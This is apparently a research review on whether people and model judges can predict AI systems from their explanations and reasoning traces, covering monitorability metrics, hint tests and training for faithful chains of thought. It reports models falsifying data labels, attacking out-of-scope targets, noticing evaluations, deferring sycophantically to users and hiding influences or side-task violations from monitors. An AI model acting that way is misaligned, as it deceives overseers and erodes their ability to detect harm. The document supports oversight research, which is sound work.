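The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. One might expect a model with special knowledge of its own workings to do better than an outsider. Mayne and colleagues' swap test seems to show such an advantage. The test replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the NSGs for the three largest or strongest models in each family.

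| Family | Own explanation | Other family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. But the effect is small, and with baselines of a little over 70 percent, it amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred. The substitutes kept about 90 percent of the original NSG.

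The difference may come partly from the model's written reasoning. A model that reasons before replying can consult that text when it explains itself, while the model that supplies the substitute explanation has never seen it. But this can't explain all of the difference, because the Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had a small advantage, which fell to 0.8 points when Mayne and colleagues included all the Gemma models. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept an advantage of 3.4 points and GPT-5.2 kept one of 8.9 points, although the GPT-5.2 figure has a margin of error of more than four points.

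Even when a model did no separate reasoning, it sometimes wrote its explanation before its answer. The explanation could then shape the answer, as a chain of thought does. Comparing explanation-first and answer-first responses would show how much this affects the results.

A simpler account is that the swap test compares explanations of two different models, since in the substitute the other model explained its own answer, not the first model's. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different reasons when both predicted that an employee would leave. If each model tends to reuse its reasons for the next employee, a judge will predict each model better from that model's own explanation, even if neither model can observe how it reached its answer.

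Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The swap test doesn't establish this, because the other models never saw how the explained model answered other questions. An outsider who had seen hundreds of that model's answers might have noticed that it gives great weight to low pay.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits affect its own behavior, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. They then reversed the roles. In both cases, the other model predicted the behavior as well as the model itself did. They found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own behavior, although they note that earlier experiments with planted hints had given conflicting results.

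The two studies are compatible. A model's explanations can reflect its particular habits, as the swap test suggests, and an outsider may still be able to learn those habits from examples. Karvonen and colleagues' result is also limited to two small models answering yes/no questions, and larger models may know more about themselves or express it better in free text. In a more decisive swap test, another model would see many of the explained model's answers and then explain the next one. If the explained model's own explanations still helped judges more than the other model's, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

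## Reasoning traces that people find hard to follow

Most of the explanations in these studies are short enough for a reader to remember while predicting the next answer. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, write much longer chains of thought, often called reasoning traces.

For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model's average trace length fell between 686 tokens, for Gemma 3 12B, and 5,716, for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B. A trace of 5,716 tokens is roughly 4,300 words, or 18 minutes of reading.

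Long traces are also repetitive. In traces from DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, 16 to 31 percent of sentences closely resembled an earlier one. Traces contain abandoned attempts too, so a judge has to work out which claims still hold at the end. If a model writes that all birds can fly and corrects this for penguins thirty sentences later, a judge who misses the correction will make the wrong prediction. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in traces complained that the text was too long and had no summary. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or the model corrected itself.

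The language of reasoning traces can also be strange. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese. It also gives an example of the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. In an extreme case from GPT-5's internal reasoning, the words "Ear illusions" appear among stray quotation marks. A more ordinary sentence can be more misleading. For example, a small model that Sullivan and Koller trained referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

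### Why training on final answers can change the text

Developers train much of this reasoning with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful outputs more likely. In the simplest version, which Sullivan and Koller analyze, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The expected reward for a question is then:

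reward = sum over all possible traces of (probability of the trace × probability of the correct answer after that trace)

This formula does not include readability, so a model that reasons in plain English and one that reasons in fragments receive the same reward if they are equally accurate. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to imitate every word of the example traces.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output, which is large when the model rarely produces what people would write. They prove that training on answers alone permits unlimited drift. They consider a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing increasing amounts of this model into the original never lowers the reward and makes drift grow without limit. Supervised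 fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed bound, but the bound depends on the examples, so a model trained on unreadable traces may still write them.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the proof shows what can happen under this kind of training, not what usually happens. Another theorem shows that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers cannot make the traces of the most advanced models easier to monitor without harming performance.

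The theorem is weaker than that because its measure of drift covers answers as well as traces. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that wrote perfect English and never gave a wrong answer would have infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as language drift. Better evidence for a tradeoff comes from DeepSeek, which found that discouraging R1-Zero's language mixing improved readability but reduced performance.

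Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in others. They cut off each trace at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three other small models act as judges, guessing the final answer without seeing the problem. This is a prediction test, but the judges predict the answer that the trace leads to, so a trace that reveals its answer early scores well.

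For Llama and Gemma, the judges predicted less well from the reinforcement-learning traces. The summary score, which is negative when those traces make prediction worse, was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma. For Qwen it was 0.02, which is practically no difference. Sullivan and Koller think drift arises when a model has to discover new behavior. Before training, Qwen already reached the correct answer to about 61 percent of the problems, while Llama and Gemma could solve fewer than 10 percent. Qwen's main improvement was learning to stop after answering. Their explanation fits these results, but it rests on one dataset and three models that differ in other ways.

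They then replaced the judges with models from other runs of the same training. For Llama and Gemma, these judges also did worse with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, which suggests that each run changes the model differently. If so, researchers can't assume that a closely related model will make a good judge.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, found a seemingly opposite effect. They removed explicit statements of the answer from one model's trace, gave the trace to five models, and measured how often the five agreed with one another. On medical calculations, sharing a trace raised agreement from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, including agreement on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning made traces more effective at this, raising agreement from 11 to 39 percent with one small model's traces and from 25 to 46 percent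 with another's.

The two results are compatible. Pal and colleagues compared a model's traces before and after reinforcement learning, while Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions. Reinforcement learning could improve a weak model's traces and still leave them harder to follow than traces modeled on worked solutions. Pal and colleagues' test measures whether a trace leads other models to the same answer to the same question, not whether they can predict what the first model will answer next.

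### Ratings of legibility

Researchers can also rate how readable the traces are, but the ratings can depend on how the model is set up. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post by nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong, repeats an experiment from Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. GPT-4o graded three DeepSeek-R1 traces for each of 100 difficult science questions. The repetition used the same code but a different company's servers.

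| | Jose's original data | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

(Jose's paper gives higher percentages of illegible traces, which nostalgebraist could not reproduce from the data.)

The first company had probably set up the model badly, since its version was both less readable and less accurate. Jose found the replication convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had scored some traces as highly illegible when they were readable but hard to follow. Anyone who tests traces for simulatability should first check that the hosted model performs as well as it should, because a poor score may come from a faulty setup.

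Illegible text might still help the model that writes it. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found that removing the illegible parts considerably reduced accuracy. The repetition is evidence against this. On questions where the original traces were highly illegible, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent in the repetition. Jose replied that illegible reasoning may be better than none but worse than readable reasoning, which would reconcile the two findings.

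Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had people rate traces for questions about events that overlap in time. They compared four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations based on them, and correct reasoning that a program had generated. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind, using five examples. (The abstract and the description of the study give 100 participants in total, but another passage gives 125.)

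People rated the R1 traces 3.4 on average on a five-point scale of interpretability, and rated the summaries between 4.2 and 4.6 on every statement. They also found the traces more mentally demanding (4.65, compared with 2.87 for the summaries). But when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on the different texts, training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four. They conclude that developers should use traces to improve performance and write separate explanations for people.

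One of the statements people rated was that they "could anticipate the next steps or conclusions", but nobody checked whether the people who agreed could do so. The accuracy results don't show this either, because a text can be good training material without helping a reader predict the model that wrote it.

Pal and colleagues also asked fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate how clear and easy to follow the traces were. The traces that led models to agree more often also received better ratings, but the comparison covers only four ways of producing a trace. Most participants lacked the medical knowledge to use the traces for a task, so Pal and colleagues asked only for their impressions.

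### What people understand

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, directly tested how well people understand reasoning traces. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 GSM8K problems and split the traces into sentences. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest of the text leading up to the later one, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence.

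Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed the trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the changed target sentence would begin.

Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a technical background or experience with AI. On half the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40 percent of the time (42 in the abstract). With 25 such questions, the margin of error is about 19 points, so this figure is also compatible with chance.

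Accuracy was 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent for Qwen's. A score below chance suggests that people were following a cue that pointed to the wrong sentence. This could happen in a question where James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find". People might naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

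The test therefore partly measures whether people can tell which remark affects the wording of a later sentence. When a fact appears twice, deleting one mention may have no effect even if the model needs the fact. Levy and colleagues are right that people misjudge how the model uses its text, but their test doesn't show that people misunderstand the calculation.

It also doesn't show that people can't predict the model. Both models solved all 15 problems, so a participant who failed every question could still predict, without reading the trace, that the model would answer 720 meters if the sprints were 80 meters long. These problems would therefore also make a poor simulatability test.

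Other comprehension questions are closer to what a user wants to know. *ReTrace* (2025) compares ways of displaying a trace and asks participants to summarize the model's main strategy, identify the step at which it became confident, and estimate how much of the reasoning went into checking. Someone could answer these questions correctly and still fail Levy and colleagues' test. They could also understand the model's strategy on one problem without knowing how it will handle the next.

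### When people and model judges read differently

A model judge may be able to use text that people can't. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had models compress documents without keeping them readable for people. The compressed versions mix languages, abbreviations, emojis and arrows. One test used ten long texts, with three multiple-choice questions about each. University students did worse with the compressed versions than with the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy remained high.

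This measures comprehension of documents that models had deliberately encoded, so the result may not hold for reasoning traces. But it shows that a model's ability to understand a text is weak evidence that people can.

Models can also have trouble with text from other models. In a larger test, a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of questions correctly from the original documents, 90 percent from versions compressed by GPT-5.4 and 70 percent from versions compressed by Kimi. It did better with GPT-5.4's versions than with its own, at 79 percent. (The models compressed the text to different degrees, which may account for part of this.)

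Length may affect people and models differently too. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models a problem and the beginning of a trace, and measured how often the small models reached the correct answer. They used only problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, so a correct answer always matched the answer of the model that wrote the trace. The score still mainly measures how much the trace helps with solving the problem, since a small model may reach the answer on its own.

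Longer traces tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking's long, repetitive traces ranked first for helpfulness, while those of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model and one of the more concise, ranked eleventh. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness, so Roytburg and colleagues oversimplify when they state in their abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest. No people took part, so it is unclear whether the detail that helped small models would help a person or add to the overload.

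These differences make a model judge's score hard to interpret. A judge may predict well from a trace that doesn't help people, or badly from one that contains the necessary information in a form the judge can't use. For example, Mayne and colleagues' judges gained less from Qwen's full reasoning than from its explanations. The length, wording or content of the reasoning could have been responsible.

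### A test that would separate the causes

A researcher could separate these causes by giving people and model judges the same traces and counterfactual inputs. Both would make each prediction first without the trace and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* prompts its judge to rely on the explained model's style, content and reasoning even when they are wrong, and the researcher could give people the same instruction.

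Each trace would come in three versions: the original, a paraphrase in ordinary English that keeps every claim and abandoned attempt in the same order, and a summary that leaves out repetition and dead ends. Each person would read only one version of a trace, because reading the summary first would make the original easier to follow.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People and model judges both gain from the original | The trace is readable enough to be useful |
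| Model judges gain from the original, people only from the rewritten versions | The wording is an obstacle for people |
| Model judges gain from the original, people only from the summary | The length or the abandoned attempts are an obstacle for people |
| Both gain only from the rewritten versions | The wording is an obstacle for both |
| Neither gains from any version | The trace says little about the model's next answer, or the rewriting lost what mattered |

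The main difficulty is that the capable model needed for the rewriting may repair the reasoning or add its own. In Mayne and colleagues' swap test, other models' explanations helped nearly as much as the explained model's own, so this problem could be serious. The rewriting model should therefore never see the counterfactual inputs. As a control, it should also explain the original answer without seeing the trace. If this explanation helps the judges as much as the summary does, the summary's benefit may not come from the trace.

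A second check, based on work by Pal and colleagues, is to give the explained model the paraphrase in place of its own trace and let it finish from there. If the model often reaches a different answer, the paraphrase has changed something it was using.

Asking the explained model to write more clearly can't show whether people could have used its original reasoning trace. One of Hase and Potts's prompts, for example, tells the model that a simulator will read its chain of thought and have to predict its answer to another question, and asks it not to leave out any important factor. This may produce a better explanation, but it may also change how the model reasons.

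Synthetic problems like those in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) would be useful because their quantities and dependencies are known, so a program can check a trace and identify why it is invalid. The researcher could then tell whether a wrong prediction came from an error in the trace or from a judge misreading it. The problems would have to be hard enough that judges can't predict the answers by solving them.

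None of these studies tests whether both people and language models can predict a model from its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller test prediction, but only with model judges and only for the answer the trace leads to. Zhu and colleagues compare people with a model on documents rather than reasoning traces. Bhambri and colleagues compare traces with summaries, but the only data they collect from people are ratings.

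The human part would be affordable. Suppose the original traces don't help people at all, the paraphrases raise their accuracy by 10 points, and reading either version changes three predictions in ten. The study would need about 460 readings of each version, each of a different trace, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reading all three versions would take about 280 hours, at 18 minutes for an original or a paraphrase and under a minute for a summary. At the $12 an hour that Bhambri and colleagues paid, this would cost about $3,400, plus pay for the time people spend making their predictions.

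## What simulatability says about oversight

People who oversee a model need a warning when it does something harmful, such as deleting a customer's data or falsifying a result. They rarely need to predict its answers to ordinary questions. But a simulatability score averages over many questions, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Harmful behavior may also be rare, and a model with a reason to hide it may leave it out of its reasoning.

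### Average scores and rare harm

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how rare serious misbehavior can be. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged 34 of the results, or 0.063 percent, for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task.

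A simulatability test using 1,000 of the coding tasks, chosen at random, would have a 53 percent chance of including no flagged actions. A judge who always predicted acceptable behavior would be right 99.94 percent of the time but would never give a warning. An explanation that let the judge foresee every flagged action would raise accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, far less than the margin of error in any of the tests described so far.

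Predictability could still help indirectly. An overseer who knows what a model normally does could investigate whenever it does something else. But Mayne and colleagues' judges mispredicted about 18 percent of answers after reading the explanations. At that rate, an overseer would have to investigate about 1,800 of 10,000 actions, of which at most about six would be harmful.

A harmful action can be easy to predict. Suppose a model rejects every loan application from a woman and explains that this is its rule. A judge who reads the explanation will predict every rejection, so the model gets a perfect simulatability score. A model that recommends films by choosing at random among equally good ones is harmless, but a judge will predict its choices little better than chance.

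When a model reasons about a rule, readers may also expect it to follow that rule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. In a group of runs likely to lead it outside the permitted scope, Astra reasoned about the scope in its chain of thought every time, but still often attacked simulated targets outside it. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. The average of the two rates, about 6 percent, doesn't describe Astra's behavior under either set of instructions.

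A simulatability score estimates how well a judge will do, on average, under conditions like those of the test. Worst-case assurance would have to hold under the conditions most likely to produce harm, including when the model has a reason to conceal something. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't provide that assurance. For example, Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm. The rate is therefore below about 0.015 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but only for prompts that include the explanation. Without the explanation, the rate was more than ten times that upper bound.

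A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 51 percent at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Simulatability tests have a similar weakness. A question about penguins gives a model no reason to conceal how it decides, so a good score on such questions doesn't show that its reasoning would still be informative if it had a reason to conceal something.

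### Hints: predicting and monitoring at once

Researchers can make a prediction test more like oversight by adding something to the prompt that may sway the model and checking whether a judge notices its influence. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the model answers A. A judge reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model would have answered without the remark. The researchers then delete the remark and ask the model again to check the prediction.

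If the model now answers B, the remark changed its answer, and a judge who predicted B has both simulated the model correctly and detected the influence. If the model still answers A, the same prediction is a false alarm. Hase and Potts use only questions with two options, so predicting a different answer amounts to detecting an influence.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a counterfactual problem. It defines an intervention, such as a hint, as causing an outcome if the outcome occurs with the intervention and wouldn't occur without it. A hint that changes the model's reasoning but not its answer therefore doesn't count as a cause of that answer.

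When a model's answers vary, nobody can be sure which ones a hint caused. Suppose a model answers A in 60 of 100 runs without the hint and in 90 of 100 with it. The hint must have caused at least 30 of the 90 A answers, since only 60 runs would have produced A without it. It can't have caused more than 40, because only 40 runs would have produced a different answer. So a perfect judge should flag only 33 to 44 percent of the A answers, and the counts don't show which ones. Hase and Potts reduce this problem by usually having the model choose its most likely next word, so it normally gives the same answer to the same prompt.

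The hint test is easier than real oversight because the judge sees the question with and without the hint, so they know which influence to look for. Someone reading a model's reasoning about a loan application would have to come up with the possible influences themselves, such as the applicant's sex, age or address.

### Recall, false positives and the G-mean

Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when most answers are unaffected by the hint. In this invented example, a judge reads 1,000 answers to questions with hints:

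| | Judge detects an influence | Judge detects none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint changed the answer | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| The hint did not change the answer | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the judge detects, here 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that the judge wrongly flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5 percent. The G-mean combines the two:

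G-mean = √[recall × (1 − false-positive rate)] = √(0.60 × 0.95) = 0.755

The judge's accuracy is 88 percent. A judge that flagged no answers would still be 80 percent accurate, but its recall and G-mean would be zero. A judge that flagged every answer would also have a G-mean of zero, because its false-positive rate would be 100 percent. Flagging answers at random gives an expected G-mean of at most 50 percent, reached when half of them are flagged. A cautious judge can score lower than this and still be informative. For example, a judge with a recall of 12 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent has a G-mean of only 34 percent, but it is four times as likely to flag an influenced answer as an uninfluenced one.

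*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) leaves out the square root and uses g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly leaves alone. In the example, g-mean² is 0.57, so the same monitor looks worse on this scale.

The G-mean also doesn't reflect how common the influence or behavior is, which greatly affects the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 87 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, for a G-mean of 92 percent. If hints changed 350 of 1,000 answers, the monitor would raise about 305 correct alarms and 20 false ones. If 34 of 54,218 coding tasks involved serious misbehavior, it would catch about 30 of them but raise about 1,600 false alarms, so only one alarm in 56 would be correct.

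### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers could train models directly on a simulatability score calculated by a language-model judge. Hase and Potts do this with a method they call Counterfactual Simulation Training.

1. They make pairs of questions. In one version of the training, the original question contains a hint and the counterfactual question is the same without it. Six kinds of hint are for training and six others are only for testing. They include a user's opinion, an outside authority and a fake answer key. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, as described earlier.
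2. The explained model answers both questions, writing a chain of thought first. It normally gives one response to each original question with a hint, and 16 responses when the pairs are generic.
3. A language-model judge predicts the answer to the counterfactual question, once with the chain of thought and once without it. If it is right with the chain of thought, Hase and Potts label the chain of thought faithful.
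4. If no chain of thought for a question is faithful, an untrained copy of the explained model rewrites one. For a hint that changed the answer, the rewritten version states this openly. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the judge predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful chains of thought more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Hase and Potts then collect new responses and repeat the process, for up to six rounds.

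Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the training minimizes this loss for each pair of faithful and unfaithful responses:

loss = −R × log(probability of the faithful response) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − probability of the unfaithful response)

Hase and Potts weight each example by R, which they set to 5 when reading the chain of thought turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse, and lower otherwise. Setting R too high can teach the model to follow hints more often. Without the chain of thought, the judge seldom predicts that a hint will change the answer, so it is usually wrong only when the hint did change it. Most examples in which the chain of thought helps are therefore examples of a model following a hint. With a weight of 5, the larger models followed hints about as often as before.

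Hase and Potts also include many of the counterfactual questions in the training data with the model's existing responses, to keep its answers stable. The training therefore mainly changes what the model reports about the hint, and the model may still follow it.

In one example from Hase and Potts, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, reasoned that eating the doughnut was rude but probably not unacceptable, and answered "no". (Hase and Potts write that this chain of thought doesn't mention the opinion, but the version they print does.) After training, the model reasoned that people would typically consider the act unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's view, and again answered "no". A judge can now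 tell that the model would have answered "yes" without the user's remark, so an overseer can see the sycophancy even though training didn't reduce it.

### What the training improved

The results depend heavily on what the model has to reveal. The table compares several of them.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, SNLI | Recall | 12% | 87% |
| Hints for an answer, MMLU | G-mean | 34% | 72% |
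| Hints against an answer, MMLU | G-mean | 53% | 57% |
| Generic questions, SNLI | Simulatability gain | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Generic questions, ETHICS-justice | Simulatability gain | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

SNLI questions are about whether one sentence follows from another, MMLU questions test academic knowledge, and ETHICS-justice questions are about whether a justification is reasonable. The two MMLU rows are for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and the others are for gpt-oss-120b.

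The rise in recall on SNLI is the most impressive result because the false-positive rate stayed below 3 percent, so the model didn't just learn to attribute every answer to the hint. A judge that saw only the answers did no better after training, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. The recall and false-positive figures imply that the G-mean rose by about 57 points, yet Hase and Potts report gains of 31 to 48 points for their four main datasets. The recall figures may come from a different run or averaging method.

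The training also carried over to new hints and new subjects. Training a smaller OpenAI model on MMLU questions with hints raised its G-mean from 55 to 90 percent on science questions, from 36 to 64 percent on ethical questions and from 25 to 72 percent on medical exam questions. Asking for honest reasoning helped much less. When Hase and Potts told the Qwen model exactly how they would test its chain of thought, its G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training.

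It was much harder to train the Qwen model to report hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect. These hints changed its answer about as often as hints in favor of an answer did (18 percent of the time, compared with 22). The model learned to report them perfectly on the training questions but hardly improved on new ones. Hase and Potts suspect that this is because language models have trouble with negation. A developer who trains a model to admit that a user persuaded it to choose an answer can't assume that it will also admit that a user persuaded it to reject one.

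On generic SNLI questions, the judge's accuracy rose by about two points. The simulatability gain grew by 0.9 points, so about half of the improvement came from answers that were easier to predict even without the reasoning. On legal questions and one set of ethical questions, Hase and Potts attribute the whole improvement to more consistent answers. Consistency may be useful to people who rely on the model, but they learn no more from its reasoning than before. On MMLU, generic questions brought no improvement.

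One side experiment suggests why generic questions are harder. The hint appeared only in the counterfactual question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect its answer. It didn't know which kind of hint would appear, so it guessed. A chain of thought about a fake answer key didn't help the judge predict the effect of a professor's opinion. A generic question can change almost anything, so no chain of thought can cover every possibility.

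Hase and Potts trained for hints and generic questions separately, and improvement on one did not carry over to the other. Learning to mention a professor's opinion, for example, did not teach a model to give reasons that generalize to new questions. An overseer can therefore learn only a limited amount from either score, since the hint score covers influences like those the researchers planted and the generic score covers ordinary questions. Hase and Potts describe their hints as somewhat artificial and do not tie either kind of test to a specific threat.

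### Training to satisfy a model judge

All the judges in these experiments were language models, mainly from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so the 87 percent is a model judge's recall. A person would probably do well on the doughnut example, in which the model writes in plain English that it is deferring to the user. But nobody tested whether people can use the trained chains of thought in general.

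The training method may affect how readable a model's reasoning is. When an untrained model does the rewriting, the new text starts out in that model's ordinary style. With rewriting, the average length barely changed, from 137 words before training to 133 after. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the average rose to 187 words. Reinforcement learning also took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78 percent, while rewriting took two.

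Neither method rewards readability for people. The reward depends on whether the judge predicts correctly, and a model judge can extract information from text that people find hard to follow. A model could in principle settle on a phrase that lets the judge infer that a hint mattered, even though a person would overlook it. Hase and Potts report no sign of this, but their scores would not reveal it.

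Training might also tailor the chain of thought to what a particular judge knows. A chain of thought that leaves out a fact the judge already knows will still earn the full reward, even if a person needs that fact to make the prediction. A related problem arose in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where judges often made similar predictions whatever explanation they received. Rewarding correct predictions that don't depend on the explanation would do little to make a model's explanations informative. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by comparing predictions with and without the chain of thought, and by choosing generic questions on which the judge and the model disagree.

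Their method has an advantage over training on human approval. The reward depends on how the model actually answers the other question, so a chain of thought that only sounds honest gets no extra reward. A chain of thought that falsely attributes the answer to a hint will mislead the judge, just like one that omits a hint the model followed.

Developers worry that rewarding particular content in a chain of thought could teach a model to hide what it would otherwise write. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, and is looking for ways to encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment. Hase and Potts's method led to improvement on hints they kept out of training, which is some evidence that it doesn't make models conceal similar influences. This result isn't evidence about serious misbehavior, where a model might have more reason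 to conceal something.

It would help to run a small experiment in which people read chains of thought from before or after training and predict what the model would answer without the hint. If their recall were 30 percent before training and 60 percent after it, about 42 influenced answers from each stage would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent judgments. The experiment would also need answers that the hint had not changed, to measure false positives.

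### How developers measure monitorability

OpenAI tests its models with an evaluation suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. In each test, a model performs a task and a monitor, also a language model, answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI describes three types of test. Intervention tests change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the model's answer. In process tests, the monitor identifies steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof. In outcome-property tests, the monitor answers a question about a feature of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring of a coding task.

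Only the intervention tests closely resemble simulatability, because the correct judgment depends on what the model would have done otherwise. In the other two types, the monitor has to work out what happened in a single run. For example, a monitor could identify the theorem in a proof without being able to predict how the model would approach the next problem.

An intervention test must first establish that the intervention has an effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer uses the same suite, describes collecting 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it. The developer uses some responses to choose cases in which the intervention has an effect and others to calculate the score. Separate responses are needed because an intervention can appear to have an effect by chance. Suppose a hint has no effect and the model chooses the hinted answer half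 the time. In about 8 percent of such cases, the hinted answer will appear at least 20 percentage points more often in the 30 responses with the hint than in the 30 without it. If a researcher calculated the score from the same responses used to choose the cases, the monitor would lose credit for failing to detect an effect that didn't exist.

On this suite, Astra's chains of thought were less informative to a monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence, some of them nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote more. The decline is recent, since thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI system card, describes that model's monitorability as mostly similar to past models'.

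OpenAI added a patient's opinion to the prompts for a set of health questions. The opinion changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but Astra's chain of thought, even at longer lengths, contained what looked like an independent reason. A judge who relied on that reason would expect the same answer without the opinion and would sometimes be wrong. Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so someone who reads only the chain of thought may miss an influence that the model mentions to the user.

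Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs generally scored higher than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test that instructed the models to carry out a hidden side task, the monitor scored higher on Astra because Astra hid the violation less well. OpenAI states that Astra was no less inclined to hide it. Other differences came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol, or from disagreement between the monitor and the grader about what counted as a violation. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities, but OpenAI's results show that the two are hard to separate in practice.

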